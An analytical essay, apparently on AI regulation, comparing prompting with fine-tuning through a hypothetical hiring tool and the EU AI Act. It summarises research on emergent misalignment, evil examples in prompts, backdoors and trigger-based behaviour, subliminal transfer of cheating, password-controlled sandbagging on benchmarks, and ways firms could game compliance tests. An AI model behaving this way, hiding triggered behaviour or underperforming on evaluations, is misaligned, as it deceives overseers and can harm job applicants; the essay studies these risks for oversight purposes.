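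Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, demonstrated one such limit with coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, so that the networks learned to estimate a coin's bias from its earlier flips. They then tried to make a network predict flips as if there were only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 20% of the time and the other 80%. A prompt could not fully do this. Mostly tails suggests the first coin and mostly heads suggests the second, but an even mixture suggests a fair coin, which is neither. Soft prompts also fell short of the best possible performance, whereas changing the weights could reach it.

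For a single coin with a known bias, a soft prompt of six trained vectors worked better than the best sequence of six ordinary tokens. Soft prompts could also make an untrained transformer predict well, so it is hard to argue that inputs only ever bring out what a model has already learned.

A model can also memorise only a limited amount from a prompt. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of question-and-answer pairs a transformer can reliably learn this way grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that each transformer has a ceiling, however long the prompt. The ceiling depends on the model, so the hiring firm cannot tell from the proof alone whether 500 decisions come anywhere near it. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues,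 2024) found, in a small experiment on predicting curves, that LoRA generally did better than soft prompts with a similar number of trained values.

These limits support the earlier argument that fine-tuning can produce behaviour that prompts cannot, but they offer little reassurance about version A. They mostly concern new skills and large amounts of new information, and a model that can already rank applicants can start placing older people lower without either.

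## Experiments comparing examples in a prompt with fine-tuning

Version A of the hiring tool resembles version B only if putting 500 decisions in a prompt has roughly the same effect as training the model on them. Dherin and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle whether it does, because the weight change that would reproduce the prompt's effect might be quite different from the one that fine-tuning produces.

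Experiments give different answers depending on whether they measure skill, style or disposition. Skill is whether a model gets a task right, such as picking out qualified applicants in the case of the hiring tool. Style is how it words or lays out its answers, such as giving reasons in bullet points. Disposition is how it behaves on subjects that the examples do not mention. The hiring tool's disposition would have changed if 500 decisions about warehouse jobs led it to mark down older applicants for office jobs.

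### Learning a task from examples

Brown and colleagues drew attention to in-context learning in 2020, when they showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples. By 2024 models could read much longer prompts, and Agarwal and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of examples could improve performance on difficult tasks. Comparisons with fine-tuning had mixed results, partly because many were unfair. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out that some earlier studies used different models or different numbers of examples for the two methods, while others stopped training after one pass through the data.

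*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on MagpieMath, a collection of math problems and solutions generated by an AI model. Three examples in the prompt gave about the same accuracy as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. In a related test with up to 1,300 examples at a time, the accuracy of two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters dropped sharply beyond 900 examples.

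Three problems contain far less mathematics than 5,000, so the models had presumably learned most of what they needed in their original training. The examples may mainly have shown them how to set out an answer. The experiment therefore shows how few examples a prompt needs to bring out a skill, which is different from teaching one. The drop beyond 900 examples is only a rough guide to version A, because newer and larger models may handle long prompts better. Still, it suggests that 500 of the firm's decisions in a prompt may not work better than 50.

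Skianis and Likas also measured how accuracy rises with the number of examples, using the same small model and short tasks as in their weight-editing experiments in the previous section. The table gives the accuracies they reported.

| Number of examples | In the prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4% | – | – |
| 4 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 70.4% |
| 8 | 85.1% | – | – |
| 16 | 89.3% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
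| 32 | 89.6% | 90.5% | 89.8% |

With four examples, prompting was seven to ten points ahead of fine-tuning. Prompting levelled off at about 89% from 16 examples, while both kinds of fine-tuning were still improving at 32 and had just overtaken it. A comparison with several hundred examples might well have favoured fine-tuning.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a more controlled test with invented languages. Each language consisted of strings of symbols that followed a hidden grammar, so it could not have appeared in any model's training data. They tested 18 models with 0.5 billion to 13 billion parameters. Each model received up to 1,024 strings, either in a prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then checked whether it assigned higher probabilities to new correct strings than to strings with a single mistake. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

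After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.78 for the Qwen family to 0.59 for Llama 3. Prompting nearly matched fine-tuning in only a few models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the symbols with ones that are rare in training data, performance dropped much more with prompting than with fine-tuning.

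When the researchers slightly changed the grammar after the model had learned it, fine-tuning lost its advantage and did about as well as putting examples in the prompt. Both methods worked only on the language closest to the original.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings were difficult for each method. Difficulty under one method was positively correlated with difficulty under the other, but the correlation tended to fall as the number of examples rose and both models got better at the task. Two hiring tools with the same overall accuracy could likewise make mistakes about different applicants, so an investigator who had examined version B could not assume that the findings applied to version A.

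These models were fairly small and had not been trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are. Larger models might learn more from a prompt, though Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to improve with size too.

### Using new facts

Fine-tuning does not always produce the larger or more useful change. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested what Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from invented facts given either in the prompt or through fine-tuning.

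One set described fictional celebrities. A training text might name Daphne Barrington and then describe her as the director of *A Journey Through Time*, and the test would give the description and ask for the name. The model answered nearly all of these questions correctly when the whole set of facts was in its prompt, but almost none after fine-tuning on the same facts. The fine-tuned model had learned to produce certain names as answers, and it gave them whatever the question.

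Prompting had a smaller advantage in other tests. It did modestly better than fine-tuning when the model had to work out from "femp are more dangerous than glon" that glon are less dangerous than femp. Its advantage was clearer on syllogisms such as "all glon are yomp; all troff are glon". In a larger invented world with 110 categories of animals and objects, prompting was better overall but helped very little with categories for which the model had only one fact.

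Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the facts in a prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences. Fine-tuning on these along with the original texts often matched or beat prompting. Fine-tuning's weakness therefore came partly from the training texts, and a company with the time to expand its data could avoid much of it.

If a business's staff handbook says that crane operators need certificate F, a model with the handbook in its prompt can probably answer which job requires certificate F, but a model fine-tuned on that sentence might not be able to. A rule that always treated fine-tuning as a more powerful modification than prompting would be wrong in such cases.

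### Adopting a style or a simple rule

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares putting examples in a prompt with fine-tuning, for nine behaviours in 18 models. The researchers either put four examples in the prompt or trained a LoRA adapter on 160 answers, then scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it followed the behaviour. The table shows how much each method added to the original model's score.

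| Behaviour | Gain from four examples in the prompt | Gain from LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Traits: answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Transformations: copying the input, returning its last word, or echoing it under a condition | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Arbitrary rules: a letter cipher and a table that pairs words at random | 0.02 | 0.87 |

The traits are matters of style, while the other two groups test simple skills. LoRA did better on all three, but it also had 40 times as many examples. The difference in examples cannot fully explain the results on the arbitrary rules, because those prompts also contained the complete 26-word table. The table was all the models needed, but they hardly ever applied it.

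The scores for traits understate how well the prompts worked. For the pirate and the critic, Gröger and colleagues measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, so a model that talked like a pirate but used different words scored poorly. In four of the models, 87% to 99% of the answers after prompting contained recognisable pirate language, about as many as after training.

The models also generated the reference answers themselves, under a system prompt that described the trait, so the adapter was trained to imitate the effect of that prompt. A firm that wanted a model to act like a pirate could have used the prompt instead of examples or fine-tuning.

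The effect of putting examples in the prompt varied widely between models. On traits, four examples raised Qwen2.5-3B's score by only 0.04, while LoRA raised it by 0.54. For Qwen3.6-27B, a much newer and larger model, the gains were 0.56 from examples and 0.61 from LoRA. Prompting came within about 0.1 of LoRA on traits for all the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models in the study, but was further behind on transformations. If this pattern holds more widely, older experiments will underestimate how closely prompts can imitate fine-tuning of style.

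Even where the two methods led to similar answers, they changed a model's internal numbers differently. LoRA shifted them in much the same direction for every question, whereas the shift from the examples depended more on the question. When Gröger and colleagues kept only the part of each shift that was common to all questions, LoRA retained 87% of its gain on traits and the examples retained 64%. These common parts were almost perpendicular, meaning that they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The difference does not matter to a user who only wants answers in French, but it is a reason to expect the two methods to give different answers to questions that nobody has tested.

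### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The most serious comparison concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad behaviour and then behaves badly in unrelated ways. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without telling users it was insecure. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

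As controls, Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, and neither group showed the effect. The security holes alone were therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention to mislead the user seems to have mattered.

The fine-tuning result has held up on later models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the training on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models, including Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times. Scores for alignment, meaning how well the answers fitted human values, fell for all four models. The training changed all the weights in the GPT models but used LoRA adapters for the Qwen models, so the effect does not depend on changing every weight.

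The kind of misbehaviour depends on the data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things. An evaluator who tested for only one kind of misbehaviour could wrongly report that a modified model was safe.

Betley and colleagues also put insecure-code examples in a prompt, and this did not produce broad misalignment. Later in 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow examples in a prompt could make some models broadly misaligned. The first result alone would strongly support treating fine-tuning differently from prompting, but the second weakens that support.

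### Eight bad answers in a prompt

Liu, Wang and colleagues followed up that finding on newer models in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026). They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a prompt containing eight questions with reckless answers, about either personal finance or extreme sports, and then asked it 64 other questions. The model gave more misaligned answers when the reckless answers appeared as worked examples, each paired with its question, than when they appeared as documents to consult. The difference was 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports.

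Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical danger, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on 35 that did not. They also tried adding an instruction to continue in the style and attitude of the text. The table shows how often Gemini's answers to these 35 questions were misaligned.

| Material in the prompt | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers as worked examples | 28.6% | 31.4% |
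| Bad answers as documents | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Bad answers as documents, with an instruction to continue in the same way | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| Harmless answers as documents, with the same instruction | 0% | 0% |

The third and fourth rows come from a separate run, in which the harmful documents without the instruction produced almost no misaligned answers. Misalignment therefore required both text containing bad behaviour and a prompt that presented that behaviour as something to continue. In one case, a user asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad. Gemini recommended cutting off the user's existing social support when the bad answers were given as worked examples, but suggested learning the language gradually and getting to know people when the same answers were given as documents.

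Liu and colleagues repeated the test with ten different sets of eight examples and found a gap every time. An AI model did most of the scoring, but human raters who did not know which version they were reading confirmed the gap.

The effect did not appear in every model. xAI's Grok 4.1 showed a gap of 10.9 points for finance, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. A group of smaller Qwen and Mistral models did not show a consistent gap, even with 128 examples. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these results show how much models can differ, but not which current ones are vulnerable.

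More examples did not make the problem worse either. Gemini's gap for finance was widest with two to eight examples and shrank in longer prompts, as the model refused more often. A regulator who limited the number of examples would have missed the most harmful prompts in this experiment.

### Why the findings conflict

The type of data probably explains much of the disagreement between Betley and colleagues' result and the later ones. Betley and colleagues used code in their prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues used advice. An ordinary question about loneliness resembles a request for financial advice much more than a request to complete a program.

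Evidence for this comes from fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same training material as either advice or code. In one pair, a false claim about who may donate blood became a computer function that made the same false decision. Models trained on the code versions were misaligned less often, with an average drop of 52.5%. If the format matters that much when a company changes the weights, changing it could easily remove a weaker effect produced by a prompt.

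The effect also depends on the model. A few bad examples in a prompt are harmless with GPT-5.5 but harmful with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so results from testing only one of them would not apply to the other.

The layout of the prompt is another likely cause, because the bad answers had little effect on Gemini when they appeared as documents. The number of examples is a less convincing explanation, since small sets affected Gemini and 128 examples had no consistent effect on the open models.

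None of these experiments varies the data, the model, the layout and the number of examples separately, so exactly how much each contributes is unknown. The two findings are still compatible, because insecure code in a prompt can fail to cause broad misalignment in one model while bad advice in a prompt causes it in another.

The examples in Liu and colleagues' prompts had no effect on Qwen3.5, but fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the alignment of its 397-billion-parameter version. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts used advice and the fine-tuning used code. Still, it suggests that developers need to test how fine-tuning affects a model even after they have made it robust to bad examples in prompts.

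### Similar averages, different failures

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning and prompting on four models with between 27 and 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code. They gave a second version a prompt containing eight openly evil answers, and gave a third a system prompt telling it to be evil. Another AI model then used a scale from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil) to score the versions' answers to 2,000 questions from real users.

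| Method | Average score for evil | Correlation with distance from the insecure-code data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | 0.43 |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |

The system prompt had by far the largest effect, which counts against the view that changing the weights is always more dangerous. The comparison between fine-tuning and the eight answers is less informative, because the fine-tuning used code while the eight answers were openly evil text. The scores are also approximate, since the scoring model's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.6 with those of human raters.

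The last column shows how misbehaviour varied with the question asked. Li and colleagues used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each question was from the insecure-code data. Fine-tuned models misbehaved less often on questions farther from that data. Neither kind of prompt produced the same pattern. For the evil system prompt, the correlation between distance and misbehaviour ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another.

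So two modified models could have the same average score but fail on different questions. The CAPA measure described earlier might detect this difference because it compares individual answers. An evaluator could predict fairly well where a fine-tuned model would fail by looking at its training data, but the same method would not work for a prompted model.

The two kinds of misbehaviour also differ in how easily a company can remove them. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then, to repair it, trained further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But with a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code data, it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight questions, so the further training had hidden part of the problem.

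Removing the effect of a prompt was easier in Liu and colleagues' experiments. An instruction in the user's message to continue the bad behaviour made 40% to 56% of Gemini's answers misaligned. When they added a system message telling the model to treat the material as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 105 attempts under each of the four conditions. They did not test more persistent attempts to defeat this protection. A company can also delete a bad prompt, but it may not know whether further training has fully repaired a model.

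### Harmless facts with harmful effects

A prompt can change a model's disposition even when nothing in it is harmful by itself. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B true, innocuous facts about Hitler's life, written as questions and answers. After five to ten facts, the model began to identify itself as Hitler. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53.

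The model rarely identified itself as Hitler when the prompt contained only a couple of facts, but it did so in half of its answers at around six facts and in most answers with slightly more. This abrupt change makes it hard to set a safe limit on the number of examples by testing a few prompts and drawing a straight line between the results.

Fine-tuning can have similarly odd effects. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model that behaved like the murderous robot from the first *Terminator* film when told that the year was 1984, although it had been trained to do the opposite. In both experiments, someone who checked each example for harmful content would have found little wrong. The behavioural view has an advantage here because it is based on what the model does with the examples, not on the examples alone.

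### Traits that pass through training but not through a prompt

Subliminal learning is the clearest evidence that prompting and fine-tuning are not equivalent. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write unrelated material, such as lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it became fonder of owls too. When they put the same kind of data in a prompt instead, the trait did not transfer.

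A likely explanation is that training moves the student's weights closer to the teacher's, including in ways unrelated to numbers. When the numbers are only in the prompt, the model's weights don't change, and the text contains no clue about owls.

Other researchers have since reproduced the fine-tuning result. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that preferences for politicians generally passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, but that some models did not show the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed on through eight new kinds of task, with varying strength. By contrast, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites two studies in which the effect appeared brittle. The effect is real, but a company could not rely on its presence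 or absence in any particular case.

Models can pass on more than preferences this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) transferred better letter counting, a tendency to cheat on tasks, and a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on. It also taught a student model to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, which no model could have known beforehand. On this task and on letter counting, subliminal training worked better than prompting. The researchers caution that the results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

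This could matter for the hiring tool if the firm used AI to prepare its data. The firm might ask a model biased against older people to summarise the 500 applications, and then remove every reference to age from the summaries. If the summaries still carried a hidden signal, which a person reading all 500 would not notice, an adapter trained on them might pick up the bias, while the same summaries in a prompt might not pass it on. None of these studies tested hiring, so this is only a possibility.

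### When a prompt can stand in for fine-tuning

The experiments support a conditional answer, and the conditions differ for skill, style and disposition.

| What the company wants to change | When a prompt comes close to fine-tuning or beats it | When it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A skill the model largely has | With a few examples in a familiar format | With many examples, unfamiliar symbols or an arbitrary rule |
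| Use of new facts | When the model has to reverse or combine them | When the company expands its training data with such inferences |
| Style | In some recent models, even with four examples | In many older or smaller models |
| Disposition | In susceptible models, when the prompt presents bad behaviour as a pattern to continue | In models that resist such prompts, or when the data carries a hidden trait |

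Version A meets several of the conditions for a close match. A capable model can already rank applicants, and the prompt presents the 500 decisions as a pattern to continue. It is therefore reasonable to expect versions A and B to give broadly similar treatment to applicants who resemble those in the records.

The match is less certain for applicants and jobs that the records do not cover. In Li and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning and prompting produced different patterns of failure. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, the two methods' results became less alike as the models improved. None of the experiments used hiring decisions, and most used far shorter examples than the firm's applications. To find out whether its two versions behave alike, the firm would have to build both and run them on the same applicants, including some for jobs not covered by the 500 decisions.

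## Which tests can be avoided and which can be enforced

If putting 500 past decisions in a prompt makes a model rank applicants much as an adapter would, a firm has a reason to pick whichever method the law treats more lightly. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) predicted that companies would make such choices under the AI Act. It calls this "avoision", an existing term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The company follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose.

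### Choosing a prompt to escape a provider's duties

Yew and colleagues count a tactic as avoision only if it complies with the wording of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense. In one of their historical examples, when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

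A company that uses a high-risk system made by someone else might change the system's prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it has made no substantial modification and is still only a deployer. Yew and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because in mid-2025 there was little documented avoision (conduct in the gray area between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion) of the EU AI Act.

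They define fine-tuning too narrowly, as training the last layer of a network. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, and LoRA usually adds trained matrices to many layers. They also use "prompt-tuning" to mean writing text prompts, whereas researchers normally use the term for training a soft prompt. A deployer who took the advice literally and trained a soft prompt would be doing what the Joint Research Centre study counts as fine-tuning.

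Article 3(23) depends on how an unplanned change affects a system's compliance or purpose, not on the degree of technical change. This weakens Yew and colleagues' suggestion that a deployer could claim the system had not changed enough. If a new prompt makes a CV-ranking product unfair to older applicants, the deployer has probably become its provider. Ignoring a provider's duties would then be an ordinary breach of the Act, not avoision.

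The tactic gains nothing under the rules for general-purpose models either, because ordinary fine-tuning is already far below the one-third threshold.

Prompting a model instead of fine-tuning it could work better as a way to avoid the Act's peripheral requirements. The data-quality rules for training data may not cover past decisions placed in a prompt, and a company could describe new examples as content rather than a design change to keep the exemption for systems already in use. Prompting also helps a company that expects nobody to check, because an edited prompt may leave no trace if the company overwrites the old one, whereas a new adapter is a separate file with a training record.

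Companies already use arguments of this kind, though not necessarily to avoid the law. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose software helps banks and insurers with work such as investment research. The software combines OpenAI's models with chains of prompts and document search. After taking advice from a law firm, the company concluded that it was usually a distributor, not a provider, partly because it did not alter the models and partly because it excluded high-risk uses.

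Unaltered weights are a good reason to think that Unique AI does not provide a *model*, but they have little bearing on whether it provides a *system*, which depends on who developed the product and whose name is on it. The exclusion of high-risk uses probably limits its duties more. A regulator also could not infer a motive from the choice to use prompts, since prompts are quick to change and OpenAI no longer lets new customers fine-tune.

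### Five cases under five tests

The table applies five possible tests to versions A and B of the hiring tool and to three other products. The first is a shop's chatbot whose owner adds a system prompt telling it to be warm and brief. The second is a soft prompt file that its maker sells to law firms to make a published model better at summarising contracts. The third is a coding assistant that a company fine-tunes on a few thousand of its old programs, many of them insecure. The assistant then starts giving harmful advice on other subjects, as Betley and colleagues' models did.

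Behaviour is compared with version C for the hiring tools and with the unmodified product for the others. "Purpose changed" means the product gains a high-risk use or goes beyond the use someone has assessed.

| | Weights changed? | Over a third of original compute? | Behaviour changed? | Purpose changed? | New unassessed risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring version A (decisions in the prompt) | No | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
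| Hiring version B (adapter) | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Tone-only system prompt | No | No | Yes, in style | No | Rarely |
| Soft prompt sold as a file | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Small fine-tune that alters disposition | Yes | No | Yes, if the test covers other subjects | No | Yes |

The compute test gives the same answer for a friendly greeting and for a coding assistant that has turned malicious.

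The tone-only prompt changes behaviour because it would change the wording of nearly every reply. An evaluator comparing full replies would find a large difference, while one checking only whether the chatbot gave the right opening hours would find none. Its risk is rated "rarely" rather than "no" because xAI partly blamed an instruction about tone for Grok's hateful posts in July 2025.

Whether the soft prompt changes the model's weights is disputed, because its trained numbers sit outside them. Its risk is also hard for a buyer to judge. If the summaries regularly left out termination clauses, a law firm could not tell from those numbers and might find out only from an angry client.

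Both hiring tools get a "yes" on the purpose test, and version C would too. The test therefore identifies the product that needs checking, but it doesn't show how the 500 decisions affected that product.

The same test misses the coding assistant, perhaps the most worrying case in the table. Its owner still sells it for writing code, and a coding benchmark might show that it has improved.

The entry in the last column can change without any change to the product. Once the firm has tested version A for age bias, fixed any problem and recorded the results, the risk is no longer unassessed.

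### What a regulator would have to see

A rule that gives the right answer on paper is of little use if nobody can obtain the evidence for it.

| Test | Evidence | Who usually has it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The original weights, the current ones and any adapter | The host, or the modifier if the weights are public | Misses version A, and flags harmless compression of a model |
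| Compute | The modifier's training records and the original total | The modifier has the first, the original developer the second | Misses cheap changes |
| Behaviour | Working copies of both versions, and suitable test questions | The modifier, if the host still offers the old version | Flags changes of style, and misses whatever nobody thought to test |
| Purpose | Marketing, instructions, contracts and signs of actual use | The vendor and the company using the product | Misses changes in disposition, and flags harmless tools in a listed field |
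| New risk | The earlier risk assessment and tests of the new version | Whoever carried out the assessment | Either, depending on how large an increase counts |

A regulator can easily check whether a model's weights have changed if it has the weight files from before and after. Most customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have neither file, so the regulator would have to ask the company that hosts the model.

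A system's purpose is easy to check at first because much of the evidence is public. Yew and colleagues worried that a vendor could escape the high-risk rules by calling an education product "general-purpose". The Commission's draft guidelines would close much of that gap through their approach to broadly marketed systems. Yew and colleagues also list the tactic of adding a person who approves the output. That would not help the hiring firm either, because the Commission already treats a ranking tool as high-risk even when recruiters can override it.

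Companies initially decide for themselves whether their systems are high-risk. If a company exempts its own system and an authority disagrees, the authority can correct the classification under Article 80 of the Act, as Schnurr notes. But the authority first has to learn that the system exists. Schnurr also finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider that it has modified a system. The provider may have little idea how customers use the system.

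A behavioural test is the easiest to cheat. Yew and colleagues compare the problem to Volkswagen's cars, which reduced their emissions during official tests. They cite researchers who trained GPT-4 and Claude models so that a password in the prompt controlled how well the models scored on a benchmark. Cheating with a prompt takes no training. The hiring firm could run its paired-CV test with 500 fair decisions in the prompt and then give recruiters a version with 500 biased ones. That would be deception, and to prove it the regulator would need the prompt that was in use on a particular day.

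Public documentation is unlikely to fill these gaps. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Only 1,394, or 0.033%, mentioned the Act in a relevant way, and most of those stated who was responsible for compliance without explaining how anyone had achieved it. An authority therefore could not find risky modifications by reading what their makers publish. Failing to mention the Act does not show that an owner was breaking the law, since many owners have no duties under it and others may document their work without naming it.

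Complaints from other users were no better a guide. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions that alleged a breach of the Act, but one person started ten of them.

For general-purpose models, the Commission no longer has to rely on publications. The enforcement powers it gained in August 2026 include evaluating models and restricting access to them, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Late that month it sent its first formal requests for information to several providers. *The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models already on the market. The answers about monitoring might reveal something about how customers adapt the models. National authorities will have to do most of the comparable work on hiring tools once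 the rules for those tools apply.

### What checking costs

The published cost figures cover making a whole system comply, not checking one change, and they vary widely. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Yew and colleagues cite estimates as high as €400,000 for some systems and models, and an increase in development costs of up to 17%.

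If the hiring firm replaced its examples every month and paid even the lowest of these amounts each time, it would spend about €286,000 a year, but it should not have to. According to Schnurr, the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. A firm that changed only the examples could skip repeating its cybersecurity tests and concentrate on accuracy and bias.

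There seems to be no comparable published figure for a behavioural test, but the computing cost of a narrow one is easy to estimate. The firm's plan for version A uses 200 pairs of CVs. Testing each CV separately requires 400 rankings, each with a 500,000-token prompt, or 200 million tokens in total. At an assumed price of €2 per million tokens, that would cost €400, or less with caching. Writing realistic pairs and interpreting the results would probably cost more than the computing. A full capability profile would cost even more and be less informative for this purpose.

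### Why compute is hard to count

A modifier applying the compute test has to compare two amounts of compute and usually knows only one of them, although the test looks like the most objective of the five. Endal and colleagues report that people raised this problem during the public consultation on the Commission's guidelines and also pointed out that changes that use little compute can be risky. According to the paper, the Commission's AI Office acknowledged both limitations.

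Outside estimates of training compute can be badly wrong. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and according to a passage quoted in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), many took "considerably less".

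An overestimate makes the one-third threshold too lenient. Suppose a large company fine-tunes a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Figure used for the original model | Original compute | One-third threshold | Does the company become a model provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True figure | 4.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Public estimate, twice too high | 9 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| Commission's fallback for a systemic-risk model | – | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

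The fallback applies only to companies that cannot estimate the original figure, so a company that wanted to avoid a provider's duties would be better off relying on a high public estimate than admitting that it did not know. The Commission could prevent this by supplying the figure, or a range, on request. It can obtain the figure even when a customer cannot, because developers already have to document the computing resources they used.

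None of this affects the hiring firm, whose adapter would stay below the threshold on any plausible estimate.

The consequence is more serious for laws with fixed thresholds. California's SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, and the forum post says that Anthropic's figures include that training too. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, apparently fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. Better methods can bring a developer's models below a compute threshold without any attempt to evade it. Yew and colleagues also list ways to evade one deliberately, such as training a small model on the outputs of a large one or spreading the training over many computers.

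Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using it to set shared limits on how fast companies advance. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That makes it useful for comparing the raw models that developers start from. However, it could not detect an adapter or a prompt that a customer added later.

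A numerical threshold can also give people false confidence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found a model owner who claimed that the rules for general-purpose models didn't apply because training had used less than 10^23 FLOP. The owner attributed this threshold to the Act, but it is only an indicative figure in the Commission's guidelines. Even if the owner was right about the model, someone who used it to build a hiring tool would still face the rules for high-risk systems.

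A high compute threshold leaves small companies alone, which is still a decent argument for it. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that businesses making a small modification "should not be unduly burdened" with a model provider's obligations. The threshold spares them by ignoring what the modification does, so it limits paperwork but doesn't test for risk.

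### Combining the tests

Testing every change to every product would be wasteful, so most practical designs start with a quick question and reserve the expensive work for the products that need it. The order matters a great deal. If a first screen picks out a share *s* of the risky changes, and a later test detects a share *t* of those it receives, the two together detect

s × t

With s = 0.9 and t = 0.8, the first screen and the test after it together find 72% of the risky changes. If the first screen is based on compute, s is close to zero for changes made by ordinary businesses, so even a perfect behavioural test afterwards would find almost none of the risky ones. A screen based on weights does better, but it misses version A and gives companies the incentive that Yew and colleagues describe.

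Hacker and Holweg's proposal avoids this problem because either high compute or a major new risk is enough. The compute test does little for a small firm, however, because the firm will always be under the threshold and so has to carry out the risk review every time.

A product's purpose makes a better first screen. The shop with the friendly chatbot could answer in a minute that its product does not judge anyone or control anything dangerous, and stop there. The hiring firm's product does judge people, so the firm would run its paired-CV test on whichever version it chose, A or B. The test would cost about the same for either, so the firm would have no legal reason to prefer one.

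This screen would still miss the coding assistant, so it needs a second criterion. One possibility is to require a short, general safety test for any product whose maker has trained it further or put examples of behaviour in its standing prompt. The rule should not depend on the number of examples, since a few bad ones can do more harm than many. For hosted models, the host could run the test automatically, as OpenAI already does after fine-tuning, with little burden on small firms. A company using downloaded weights would have to run a public version itself. Even this rule would miss the Grok prompt, because it contained instructions and no examples.

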